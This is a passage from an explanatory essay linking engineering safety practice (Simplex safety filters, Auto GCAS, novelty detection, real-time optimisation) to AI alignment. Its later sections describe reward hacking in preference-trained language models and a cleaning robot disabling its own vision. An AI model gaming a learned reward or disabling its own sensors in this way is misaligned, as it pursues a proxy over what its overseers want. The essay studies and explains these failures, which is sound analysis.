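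For the car, the inequality is a ≤ 8(ch/v − 1), where a is the acceleration. At the start, h is 5 m and v is 20 m/s. With c = 1, the filter immediately brakes at 6 m/s². With c = 4, it lets the car coast. With c = 5, it allows the full 2 m/s² of acceleration, but a tenth of a second later it brakes at about 3 m/s², where Simplex would have braked at the full 8 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the inequality, so a safe command always exists. For a more complicated plant, most of the effort goes into finding an h with that property.

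### Neural networks and automatic recoveries in aircraft

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 whose flight controller included neural networks that kept learning in the air. The networks were meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft by adding corrections to the controller's commands. A limiter restricted the size of those corrections, and the aircraft could revert to its conventional controller.

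John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported results in 2007 from flights in which the software simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces. Pilots flew in formation with the controller's learning switched on and with it off. Learning generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch but also brought a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The safeguards let NASA discover this in flight without losing the aircraft, but they could not fix the controller's faults.

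The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has monitored human pilots' flying on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control when the path comes too close to the ground. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5g.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

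The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and the system would then protect nobody. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment when it could prevent a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

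In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published the first edition of F3269, a standard for using this kind of design in unmanned aircraft. The standard describes monitors that can switch control from a complex function to one of several recovery functions. A later edition also allows filters that work without switching. The standard gives makers a possible route to certifying an aircraft with a learned component, since most of the proof concerns the monitors and recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with these safeguards, some confidence in the main controller is still needed.

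When a system has several recovery functions, they can conflict. A drone may be about to both hit the ground and cross into forbidden airspace. If it avoids the ground first, as a human pilot would, it may violate the airspace restriction. Engineers can design one system that accounts for both dangers together, but that costs more and takes longer to build.

### Protection and learning in chemical plants

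The process industries go further in separating protection from control. Their international standard for safety systems, IEC 61511, published in 2003, requires designers to separate the protective shutdown system from ordinary control enough that a failure in ordinary control cannot disable it. In practice, the shutdown system usually has its own sensors, computer and valves. A Simplex decision module, by contrast, often shares sensors with the controller it checks.

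The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England showed why separate sensors matter, but also that they are not enough. The level gauge on a petrol tank stuck during filling, so the control system could not detect that the tank was overfilling. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Designers can multiply the failure probabilities of two protective layers only if the layers fail independently.

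A reinforcement learning controller, which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, would fall on the ordinary side of this division. Process engineers still have to keep it within the plant's limits, because every emergency shutdown costs money and carries risks. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual mathematical framework satisfies constraints only on average, which is not good enough for most engineering systems. For example, if nine batches peak at 90°C and one runs away to 180°C, the average peak is 99°C, which meets a limit of 100°C despite the runaway batch.

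One solution is to give the learner a less dangerous task. In a design by Bloor and others, the learner sets an economic schedule, and a model predictive controller below it runs the plant. At every step, that controller uses a model to plan ahead again within explicit limits. The plant can still exceed those limits if the model is inaccurate.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) restricts the learner in another way. Operators of batch reactors usually follow a recipe, such as "start the feed pump, wait until the level reaches a set value, stop the pump", while simple feedback controllers hold each temperature or flow at its target. The method keeps the recipe and lets the learner adjust only the recipe's numbers and the feedback controllers' settings. The learner therefore makes far fewer decisions per batch,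 and operators can still read what it is doing. In a simulated polymerisation reactor, the method came close to the performance of an optimal controller. The evidence for its safety is this structure and the simulations; it has no formal certificate like the one Simplex provides.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, issue a statistical certificate for a trained controller. They test the controller in simulation under sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between passing and failing. A second model estimates the controller's risk of failure from the results. The method adds a margin based on how much that model underestimated risk for 500 other controllers. If the total is no more than 5%, the controller goes into use. If the estimate alone is above 5%, the method rejects the controller. If only the total is above 5%, the method abstains,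 and a conventional controller runs the plant.

In tests on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers that the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6% of controllers. Its mathematical guarantee is looser than these results, with at most a 10% chance that a controller is both approved and unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same pool as the 500 others, which is not true if an engineer trains twenty controllers and submits the one that looks best.

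A 10% risk may be acceptable when deciding whether to try a new controller at a plant with its own shutdown system, but it would be far too high for the shutdown system itself.

### What a filter depends on

All of these guarantees depend on a model of the plant. Suppose that when the car in the example begins its final stop, at 19.6 m/s with 24.06 m left, a wet patch cuts its braking from 8 m/s² to 7.5 m/s². The car hits the wall at 4.8 m/s, although every decision was correct according to the model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change the plant, so much that the original Simplex design no longer works for it.

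Engineers can allow for such errors by designing for the worst case. If the filter assumes the brakes can slow the car at only 6 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 33.3 m, so 20 m/s is too fast for a car 30 m from the wall. The filter is then safe on wet roads, but it makes the car slower on dry ones. Engineers cannot use this method to allow for failures they have not thought of.

Filters also need trustworthy sensors. If the distance sensor reads 1 m too high, the decision module makes the same choices as before and the car hits the wall at 3.9 m/s. Crenshaw says Simplex could not have saved the early pendulum from a faulty sensor. In an F-16, a navigation failure could in principle make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors the equipment it relies on and does not act when it detects a fault, which leaves the pilot without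 its protection.

Finally, someone has to define the unsafe states in terms the system can measure. This is easy for collisions with a wall, and process engineers can usually do it for reactor temperature. It is harder for the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because a filter that covers only walls and people will still let the robot knock over a vase that nobody listed. It is harder still for an untrusted language model, because nobody has written down an inequality that separates harmful text from harmless text.

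## How can a network tell that its input is unfamiliar?

Simplex and safety filters check a learned component's commands. This works when engineers can say which commands are dangerous. Another approach is to check the component's input and stop trusting the component when the input looks unlike its training data. Engineers call this novelty detection, and machine learning researchers call it out-of-distribution detection.

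Chemical engineers needed a way to detect unfamiliar inputs by 1990, because they had begun to diagnose plant faults with neural networks. These networks took in sensor readings and scored each possible fault. Most were backpropagation networks, in which training adjusts the weights between layers of simple units until the outputs match the examples. Some results were encouraging. Vaidyanathan found in *Process fault detection and diagnosis using neural networks* that the networks coped well with noise and faulty sensors. Networks trained only on single faults could often identify both faults when two occurred at once.

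In a 1990 paper in *Computers & Chemical Engineering*, MIT chemical engineers Mark Kramer and James Leonard showed that a network can classify its training examples correctly and still divide up the rest of the input space arbitrarily. Such a network gives a diagnosis, often a confident one, even for a reading unlike anything in its training data.

### Why distance makes the network more confident

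A typical unit in a backpropagation network, called a logistic unit, adds up its weighted inputs to get a number u, then outputs 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The unit splits the space of possible readings in two along a flat boundary. Its output depends only on which side of the boundary a reading falls and how far away it is, so the output doesn't show whether the reading lies outside the range of the training data.

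A Gaussian unit has a centre and a width σ instead, and outputs exp(−d²/2σ²) at distance d from the centre. The two behave in opposite ways far from the data:

| Distance from boundary or centre | Logistic unit, weight 2 | Gaussian unit, width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.999994 | 0.00000002 |

Suppose all the training data lie within a distance of 3 from the boundary, and a new kind of fault produces a reading at a distance of 6. The logistic unit gives a more extreme output than it gave for any training example. The Gaussian units all give outputs close to zero, which engineers can use as an alarm.

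In a 1991 article in *IEEE Control Systems*, Leonard and Kramer therefore recommended radial basis function networks, which use Gaussian units. A clustering algorithm places the units' centres among the training examples, and a linear fit then turns the units' activations into scores for each fault. Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, suggested flagging an input as novel, and possibly a new class of fault, when every unit's activation is below about 0.5. By the formula above, such an input is more than 1.18 widths from every centre.

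A radial basis network can warn the operator that an input is unfamiliar, but only if the operator sees the activations of its Gaussian units as well as the diagnosis. The scores in the diagnosis estimate probabilities, so they should add up to 1, and Kramer tried using this as a check. On a test problem with three classes, the backpropagation network's scores did not add up to 1 in some regions without training data, which gave a partial warning. The radial basis network's scores added up to about 1 everywhere, because the target scores add up to 1 for every training example and a linear least-squares fit with a constant term preserves that sum at every point, however far from the data.

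Etienne Barnard and Lodewyk Wessels replied in the same magazine in 1992. They defended backpropagation and blamed the poor results on a mismatch between technique and task. They had a point, since training a network only to separate known classes doesn't teach it where the data end. Vaidyanathan's double faults also show that a network can be right about a combination it has never seen, so a novelty alarm would sometimes reject a correct answer. But an engineer usually can't rule out new faults in a plant in advance, and the backpropagation network gives no reliable sign when one occurs.

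### A network that measures its own reliability

In 1992 Leonard, Kramer and Lyle Ungar described the validity index network in "A neural network architecture that computes its own reliability". MIT's patent on the design, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check* (Kramer, Leonard and Ungar, 1994), separates two things an operator needs to know: how much training data lies near the current input, and how well the network fits that data.

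Simple tests can miss unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a reactor's temperature and pressure always rise together. Separate limits on each sensor will accept a low temperature with a high pressure, even though that combination has never been recorded. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average of the data relative to the data's spread, handles that case. But if the data form two clusters, the average can fall in the empty space between them, and the test will then rate inputs there as the most normal.

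Their network estimates the local density of the training data instead. Each Gaussian unit h has a density ρ_h, which is the share of the training data around it divided by the unit's volume. For a new input x that activates the units by amounts a_h, the estimate is

ρ(x) = Σ a_h ρ_h / (Σ a_h + 1 − max a_h)

In a network with a single unit of density 1, the estimate near the unit's centre, where the activation is 0.9, is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Far from the centre, where the activation is 0.01, the estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99) = 0.01. Without the term 1 − max a_h, the estimate would be 1 in both places.

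The network also gives an error bar for each prediction. To calculate it, the designers record the network's error on each training example when it is trained without that example. Each unit gets a confidence limit based on the errors near it, and the network averages these limits, weighted by the units' activations. Because this average has no term for distance, it settles at the nearest unit's limit far from all the data, and the error bar can look narrow where the prediction is worthless. An operator therefore has to check the density before trusting the error bar.

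Kramer and colleagues tested the design on a simulated chemical reactor. From 114 examples, the network learned how feed temperature affects product concentration. Hotter feed normally gives more product, but above a reactor temperature of 434 K it gives less. A controller that relied on the network above that temperature would correct in the wrong direction, as if k in the shower example were negative.

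In the test, the reactor ran normally for 15 minutes, and then its feed began to warm by 1.5 K per minute. After 22 minutes the predictions were no longer accurate, and the density estimate fell below its lowest value on the training data. The highest activation hovered around 0.5 and gave a clear alarm only after 30 minutes. That eight-minute delay is long for a reactor that material passes through in about one minute. The density threshold was fragile, though, because a single isolated training example could have lowered it.

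### Oil pipelines and spacecraft antennas

Christopher Bishop had the same worry about a neural network for monitoring oil pipelines while working at AEA Technology in Harwell, England. These pipelines often carry oil, water and gas together, and operators want to measure how much of each is flowing without putting anything inside the pipe. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes sending gamma rays of two energies through the pipe along several lines and using a neural network to estimate the proportions from the readings. The fluids can flow in layers, in rings or as a mixture, and the readings depend on the arrangement as well as the amounts.

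Bishop (1993), in *Neural network validation*, wrote that industry was holding back from neural networks because it was hard to show that they would stay reliable in routine use. The journal version, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), tied reliability to the density of the training data. Training minimises the average error over the examples. If one region holds a hundredth as many examples as another of the same size, errors there add a hundredth as much to the average, so training does little to reduce them. The error can therefore grow as the density falls, although a network sometimes extrapolates correctly.

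Bishop estimated the density of the training data by placing a small Gaussian bump on each training example and averaging the bumps. To set a threshold, he assumed that novel inputs were equally likely anywhere in some large region. For example, suppose one input in 100 is novel, novel inputs are spread evenly over a range of 100 units, and familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An input is then more likely to be novel than familiar once it is more than 4.07 standard deviations from the mean. The range of 100 is a guess, but increasing it to 1,000 moves the threshold only to 4.60.

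At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Padhraic Smyth arrived at a similar design for the antennas that track spacecraft. A large antenna can fail in thousands of ways, but his network had training data for only three. Smyth pointed out in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that models which learn only to tell classes apart have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting unfamiliar data. He added a density model and an "unknown" class.

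During a trial on a 34-metre antenna in California, Smyth's monitor reported an unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes. A check of the original sensor data found large, unexplained disturbances, although the report had at first looked like a false alarm. Without the density model, the monitor also detected a problem but classified it as one of the three known faults.

Smyth cited neither Bishop nor the MIT engineers. He credited the idea of combining the two models to Richard Lippmann, a neural network researcher, and presented the work in 1993 at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. The three groups seem to have reached the idea separately, making it one of Merton's multiples, and all of them worked too early to have taken it from alignment research. But machine learning researchers could read about novelty detection in their own proceedings by the early 1990s, so the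 idea was not confined to other engineering fields.

By 1997 novelty detection had reached the people who certify equipment. Nabney, Paven and colleagues worked with Lloyd's Register, which assesses the safety of ships and industrial plant. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* recommended monitoring the novelty of inputs to any safety-critical network. One of its case studies was a commercial monitor that used brain waves to track sleep. The monitor tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the working product had no check for novelty. Its developers had tried error bars, but these were also unreliable on new data.

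### When to abstain and when to raise an alarm

Novelty detection is useful only if the system can then decline to answer. In 1957, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for when to abstain, which he analysed further in 1970. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and d for abstaining, the machine should answer only when its most likely option has a probability of at least 1 − d. For example, if a wrong diagnosis costs $10,000 and calling an engineer costs $500, d is 0.05, and the machine should answer only when its most likely diagnosis has a probability of at least 95%.

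This reject option minimises the expected loss as long as the probabilities are right. But it would accept a backpropagation network's output of 0.999994 for a fault the network had never seen. In 1993, Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson therefore proposed a classifier that abstained both when an input fell between known classes and when it was far from all of them. Jang and colleagues' certificate for plant controllers also has a reject option.

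Abstaining deals with one input at a time, but a plant produces a stream of them. Kramer described detecting faults by modelling only normal operation and raising an alarm whenever a reading falls outside the region that holds 95% of normal data. One normal reading in 20 would set off the alarm, so a plant that takes a reading every 30 seconds would have a false alarm every ten minutes on average.

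The British statistician E. S. Page had published a better test for streams in 1954, for inspecting factory output. His cumulative-sum test keeps a running total S and updates it after each reading x:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total S. For each reading, it adds x − k to S, resets S to zero if the result is negative, and raises an alarm if S exceeds a limit h. Suppose x is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its normal average, k is 0.5 and h is 5. In normal operation, S keeps returning to zero, and if the readings are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 readings. If the average rises by one standard deviation, S grows by 0.5 per reading on average, and the alarm comes after about 10 readings. A test that looks at each reading separately, with the same rate of false alarms,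 takes about 52.

Engineers can run the same test on a network's novelty scores to detect a slow drift like the one in the simulated reactor. The test is much less useful when a single unfamiliar input can cause an accident.

### Machine learning returns to the problem

Most recent machine learning work on the subject descends from "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks", which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel released in 2016. A modern classifier gives each class i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, e^(z_i)/Σe^(z_j). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating an input as suspect when the largest of these probabilities is low.

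This method is close to Chow's rule, and it worked much better than chance on images, text and speech. It also has the weakness that Kramer and Leonard described. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The method can still detect the noise, because the network's confidence in real digits is usually higher, but a user who saw 91% would not suspect anything.

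In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that classifiers made of ReLU units, the most common kind at the time, almost always become extremely confident far enough from their training data. They also proved that radial basis function networks do not. The MIT engineers had published a description of this problem, and proposed radial basis function networks as a solution, by 1991.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried training an extra part of the network to reconstruct the input, and used the reconstruction to judge the input. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) had used reconstruction to estimate how reliably networks steered a vehicle. If a network could not rebuild the picture of the road from its internal representation, its steering was less likely to be reliable.

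Hendrycks and Gimpel do not appear to cite Kramer, Leonard or Bishop. They cite recent work, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues, on the danger of classifiers that fail silently. That paper did draw on engineering, naming change detection as relevant to distribution shift and citing Michèle Basseville's 1988 survey of it in the control journal *Automatica*.

Other papers connect the fields more directly. *Novelty detection*, a 2003 review by Markos Markou and Sameer Singh in the journal *Signal Processing*, cites Bishop, and in 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener traced the reject option back to Chow. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues cited Bishop and tested his approach directly by trying density models on images. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to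 the photographs they were trained on.

For example, if an input consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the point where all of them are exactly zero has the highest density, about e^500 times that of a typical example. But typical examples lie about 32 units away from that point, and a random draw would almost never land near it. A density threshold would still accept it. Smyth had warned that density models scale badly as the number of inputs grows, and used only 2 of his 12 features for that part of the monitor.

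Machine learning researchers often measure distance or density among a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. A popular method from 2018, for example, uses the Mahalanobis distance. This helps with images, but the network learned only the features it needed to separate its classes. In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that such methods therefore measure the wrong thing. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains a feature that the network uses to separate cats from dogs. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem, and that density models also had fundamental limits.

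### Language models

Unfamiliar input is harder to define for a language model. Its training data may include much of the public internet, and users rarely know what was in it. The model assigns a probability to any text, as a density estimator would, but that probability is an unreliable sign of familiarity. An ordinary question with several spelling mistakes can get a low probability, while a familiar-looking question about a person who doesn't exist can get a high one.

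Many researchers therefore test the answer instead of the input. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured how widely they were spread over the groups. If a model names a different birthplace for the same person each time, it is probably making the answer up. The method misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as a false claim it learned in training.

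Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models guess partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule with rescaled penalties, and it too depends on the model estimating its chance of being right accurately.

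## What happens when the optimised model is wrong?

A novelty detector checks inputs that reach a model from outside. In many chemical plants, a computer also searches a model of the plant for the most profitable operating conditions and sets the plant to run under them next. If the model overestimates the profit from some conditions, the search is likely to choose them.

### Real-time optimisation

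Process engineers call this real-time optimisation. The usual version goes as follows:

1. Engineers write a model that predicts the plant's outputs and profit from its settings, such as temperatures and feed rates.
2. A computer adjusts the model's parameters until the predictions match recent measurements.
3. The computer finds the settings with the highest predicted profit that keep the plant within its limits.
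4. Controllers move the plant to those settings. Once it has settled, the computer takes new measurements and returns to step 2.

According to *Plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2000), the model of a complete ethylene plant can have hundreds of thousands of equations, and some plants were already solving such problems routinely. Although this is called "real-time" optimisation, the computer may choose new settings only once an hour or once a day.

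Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, call step 4 "quite hazardous" without extra safeguards. The hazard comes from plant-model mismatch, the difference between a plant's actual behaviour and its model's predictions. The most profitable settings often lie right at a limit, so a model that underestimates a reactor's temperature by five degrees can send the reactor five degrees over that limit. Mismatch can come from wrong parameter values, physics that the model leaves out, or disturbances. New measurements can correct the parameter values, but they can't add a reaction that is missing from the equations.

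### Why a good fit can give a bad optimum

Suppose a plant has a single setting u, and its true profit is 10u − u². The best setting is u = 5, where the plant earns 25. The engineers don't know this formula. Their model is 10u − 0.5u², which underestimates how fast costs rise.

The model looks accurate at low settings. At u = 0.5, it predicts a profit of 4.88 and the plant earns 4.75. But the model's optimum is u = 10, where it predicts a profit of 50 and the plant earns nothing.

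The natural response is to refit the model, but the plant can still settle at the wrong setting. Suppose the model is au − 0.5u², and after each move the computer chooses a so that the model matches the measured profit exactly. At u = 10 this gives a = 5, so the computer moves the plant to u = 5, which is the true optimum. The plant earns 25 there, but the refit now gives a = 7.5, and the computer moves the plant to u = 7.5. After a few more rounds the plant settles at u = 6.67 and earns 22.2.

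The model also predicts 22.2 there, so the fit doesn't reveal a problem. The error is in the gradient, the rate at which profit changes as the setting changes. A small reduction in u would raise profit by 3.3 per unit, but the model predicts no change. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes this problem, in which refitting and optimising converge on a point even though measurements could show that it is not the best.

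The model would keep the plant at u = 5 only if a were 5. It would then predict a profit of 12.5 there, half of what the plant earns. In this example, the value of a that gives the right setting makes the model bad at predicting profit.

In the 1990s Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor, in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, gave engineers a way to judge a model by the operating point it leads to. They called a model adequate if an optimisation system using it could have its optimum at the same point as the real plant's. They tested their checks on a standard reactor problem with two simplified versions of its chemistry. Naysmith and Douglas (1995) soon included the criterion in a review of the field. It is hard to apply because engineers usually don't know where the plant's true optimum is, so they can't test the model there.

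### Correcting the gradient

Modifier adaptation keeps the wrong model and corrects the optimisation problem. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2009) analysed the method in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization* and tested it on a laboratory system of three tanks. The method developed from a scheme that P. D. Roberts published in the late 1970s, so it arose independently of alignment research.

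At the current setting u_k, the computer compares the plant's measured gradient with the model's. It then adds the difference λ to the model as a straight-line term:

corrected profit(u) = model profit(u) + λ(u − u_k)

The corrected model has the same slope as the plant at u_k. The computer corrects the plant's limits in a similar way, using both their measured values and their slopes.

In the example, the plant's gradient at u = 10 is −10 and the model's is 0, so λ is −10. The corrected model has its optimum at u = 0, where the plant and the original model both have a gradient of 10. λ is then 0, and the computer sends the plant back to u = 10. The plant alternates between the two settings forever and earns nothing at either.

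The usual remedy is to apply only part of the correction. If the computer moves the plant halfway towards each recommended setting, the first move takes it from 10 to 5. The model, once corrected at that setting, also has its optimum at 5, so the plant stays there.

| Round | Refit the model | Correct the gradient, full move | Correct the gradient, half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u = 10, profit 0 | u = 10, profit 0 | u = 10, profit 0 |
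| 1 | u = 5, profit 25 | u = 0, profit 0 | u = 5, profit 25 |
| 2 | u = 7.5, profit 18.8 | u = 10, profit 0 | u = 5, profit 25 |
| 3 | u = 6.25, profit 23.4 | u = 0, profit 0 | u = 5, profit 25 |
| Eventually | u = 6.67, profit 22.2 | keeps swinging | u = 5, profit 25 |

This is the shower problem again. If the plant moves a fraction K of the way to the setting the model recommends, each round multiplies its distance from the best setting by 1 − 2K. A full move multiplies the distance by −1, so the plant keeps jumping between two settings on opposite sides of the best one. A quarter move halves the distance each time.

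The 2016 review by Marchetti and colleagues gives the theorem behind the method. If the procedure converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum, even if the model's equations have the wrong form. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, and the model also needs roughly the right curvature. For example, a model of 10u + 0.5u² has no peak, and adding a straight line can't give it one.

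Another safeguard limits the size of each move and compares the plant's actual improvement with the predicted one. If the plant does much worse than predicted, the computer goes back to the old setting and tries a smaller move. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) connects this to trust regions, a standard technique in numerical optimisation.

All of this depends on measuring the plant's gradient, which is slow and prone to error. Suppose an operator at u = 10 tries u = 9 and sees profit rise from 0 to 9. The estimated gradient is −9, but the true gradient is −10. Trying u = 9.9 gives a better estimate of −9.9. But if each profit reading can be off by 0.5, the error in that second estimate can be as large as 10, and the operator may not learn whether to raise or lower u. A plant with 20 settings needs about 20 such experiments per round and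 has to settle after each one.

Process engineers have borrowed from machine learning to reduce this cost. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) combines modifier adaptation with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide what to try next. However, most industrial systems still relied on rules of thumb and trial and error, according to *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2021).

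### Choosing what to hold constant

A plant can sometimes do without most of this optimisation. Skogestad's example is baking a cake. The baker wants a well-baked cake but can't measure that directly during baking, so they keep the oven at the recipe's temperature for the recipe's baking time. The result is usually good enough, even if the kitchen is a little cold.

Skogestad calls this self-optimising control. Engineers choose a measured quantity and a fixed target for it, and an ordinary feedback controller holds it there. They accept the choice if the loss, meaning the actual cost minus the lowest possible cost, stays small when conditions change. It is a theory of good proxies, and it has four requirements:

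- The proxy's best value should hardly change when conditions do.
- The proxy should be easy to measure and control accurately.
- The proxy should respond strongly to the plant's settings.
- If engineers use several proxies, they should not be closely correlated.

The sum of all the mole fractions in a mixture is always 1, so it meets the first two requirements perfectly, but it is useless as a proxy because no setting can change it.

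Skogestad also gives a numerical example in which the requirements conflict. The aim is to minimise (u − d)², where d is an unmeasured disturbance between −1 and 1, so the ideal setting is u = d. An engineer can hold one of three measurements at zero, each with an error of up to 1.

| Measurement held at zero | Worst loss without measurement error | Worst loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 0 | 100 |
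| 20u | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The first measurement tracks the goal exactly, but it responds so weakly that an error of 1 in the reading moves u by 10. The third is a compromise and has the smallest loss when the readings are imperfect.

He then considers a reactor that turns A into the desired product B, and B into a by-product C. The aim is to maximise B, which normally peaks at 20% of the mixture. Holding B at 20% is the worst of the eight policies he tries, though it seems the obvious one, because 20% can become unreachable at any setting when the reactions change speed. Keeping the average time that material spends in the reactor constant loses only 0.1 percentage points of B on average. But if the feed contains B instead of C, the ranking almost reverses, and holding the concentration of A constant is best. Skogestad concludes that engineers should calculate the loss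 for each policy, because physical intuition is a poor guide.

### Rewards learned from people

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is an example, as when the cleaning robot disabled its own vision.

Language model developers meet the problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

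*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a misleading feature, which only the third answer has, with a score of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

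Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Training | Share of third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Light (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.82 |
| Heavy (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.47 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, just as the profit model was nearly right at low settings. Light training therefore helps, but heavy training favours a rare answer that the reward model scores wrongly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports more generally that if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough relative to extreme values of the true goal, harder optimisation stops helping and can do harm.

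Developers can collect new feedback and retrain the reward model, much as process engineers refit a plant model. Wolf and colleagues studied this repeated retraining, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each round. Refitting in the plant example also helped at first and then stopped helping, although a reward model can change in far more ways than a plant model with a single parameter a.

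The decisive difference between optimising a plant and preference training is that a plant's profit can be measured. Modifier adaptation works because the plant supplies the true gradient, and a trust region works because someone can check whether a move increased profit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the true objective in preference training "unobserved". Researchers often measure over-optimisation against another reward model, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a well-known experiment of this kind. The experiment's results show how far two proxies diverge from each other, which may differ from how far either diverges from what people want.

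Asking people directly doesn't fully solve this. Users tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn that preference. A developer who measured the gradient of users' approval perfectly might just learn to make answers longer.

The contrast between plants and AI has exceptions on both sides. A plant's profit leaves out the smell that reaches the neighbours, unless someone puts a price on it or sets a limit. Some AI tasks have results that a computer can check, such as whether a program sorts a list correctly. On those tasks, developers can correct a proxy by comparing it with something close to the real goal.

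### Wiener and the bottle factory

Norbert Wiener's warning about automation is part of the history of both engineering and AI alignment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people can't interfere with a machine once it starts, Wiener wrote, they should be sure that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire".

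Correcting the factory's production model would not have saved the owner, because the objective itself was wrong. Wiener also worried that a person with the power to stop a machine might learn too late that it needs stopping. Real-time optimisation mostly avoids this problem by waiting for the plant to settle and measuring it before changing it again.

This part of the engineers' work did reach alignment researchers. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, quotes the warning in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

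### Working out the objective from behaviour

If people can't write down what they want, a machine might infer it from what they do. Rudolf Kalman, a control theorist, studied the mathematical problem at the core of this idea in 1964. Control engineers normally start with a cost function and calculate the best controller for it, but Kalman started with a controller and asked which cost functions, if any, it minimises. Engineers call this inverse optimal control.

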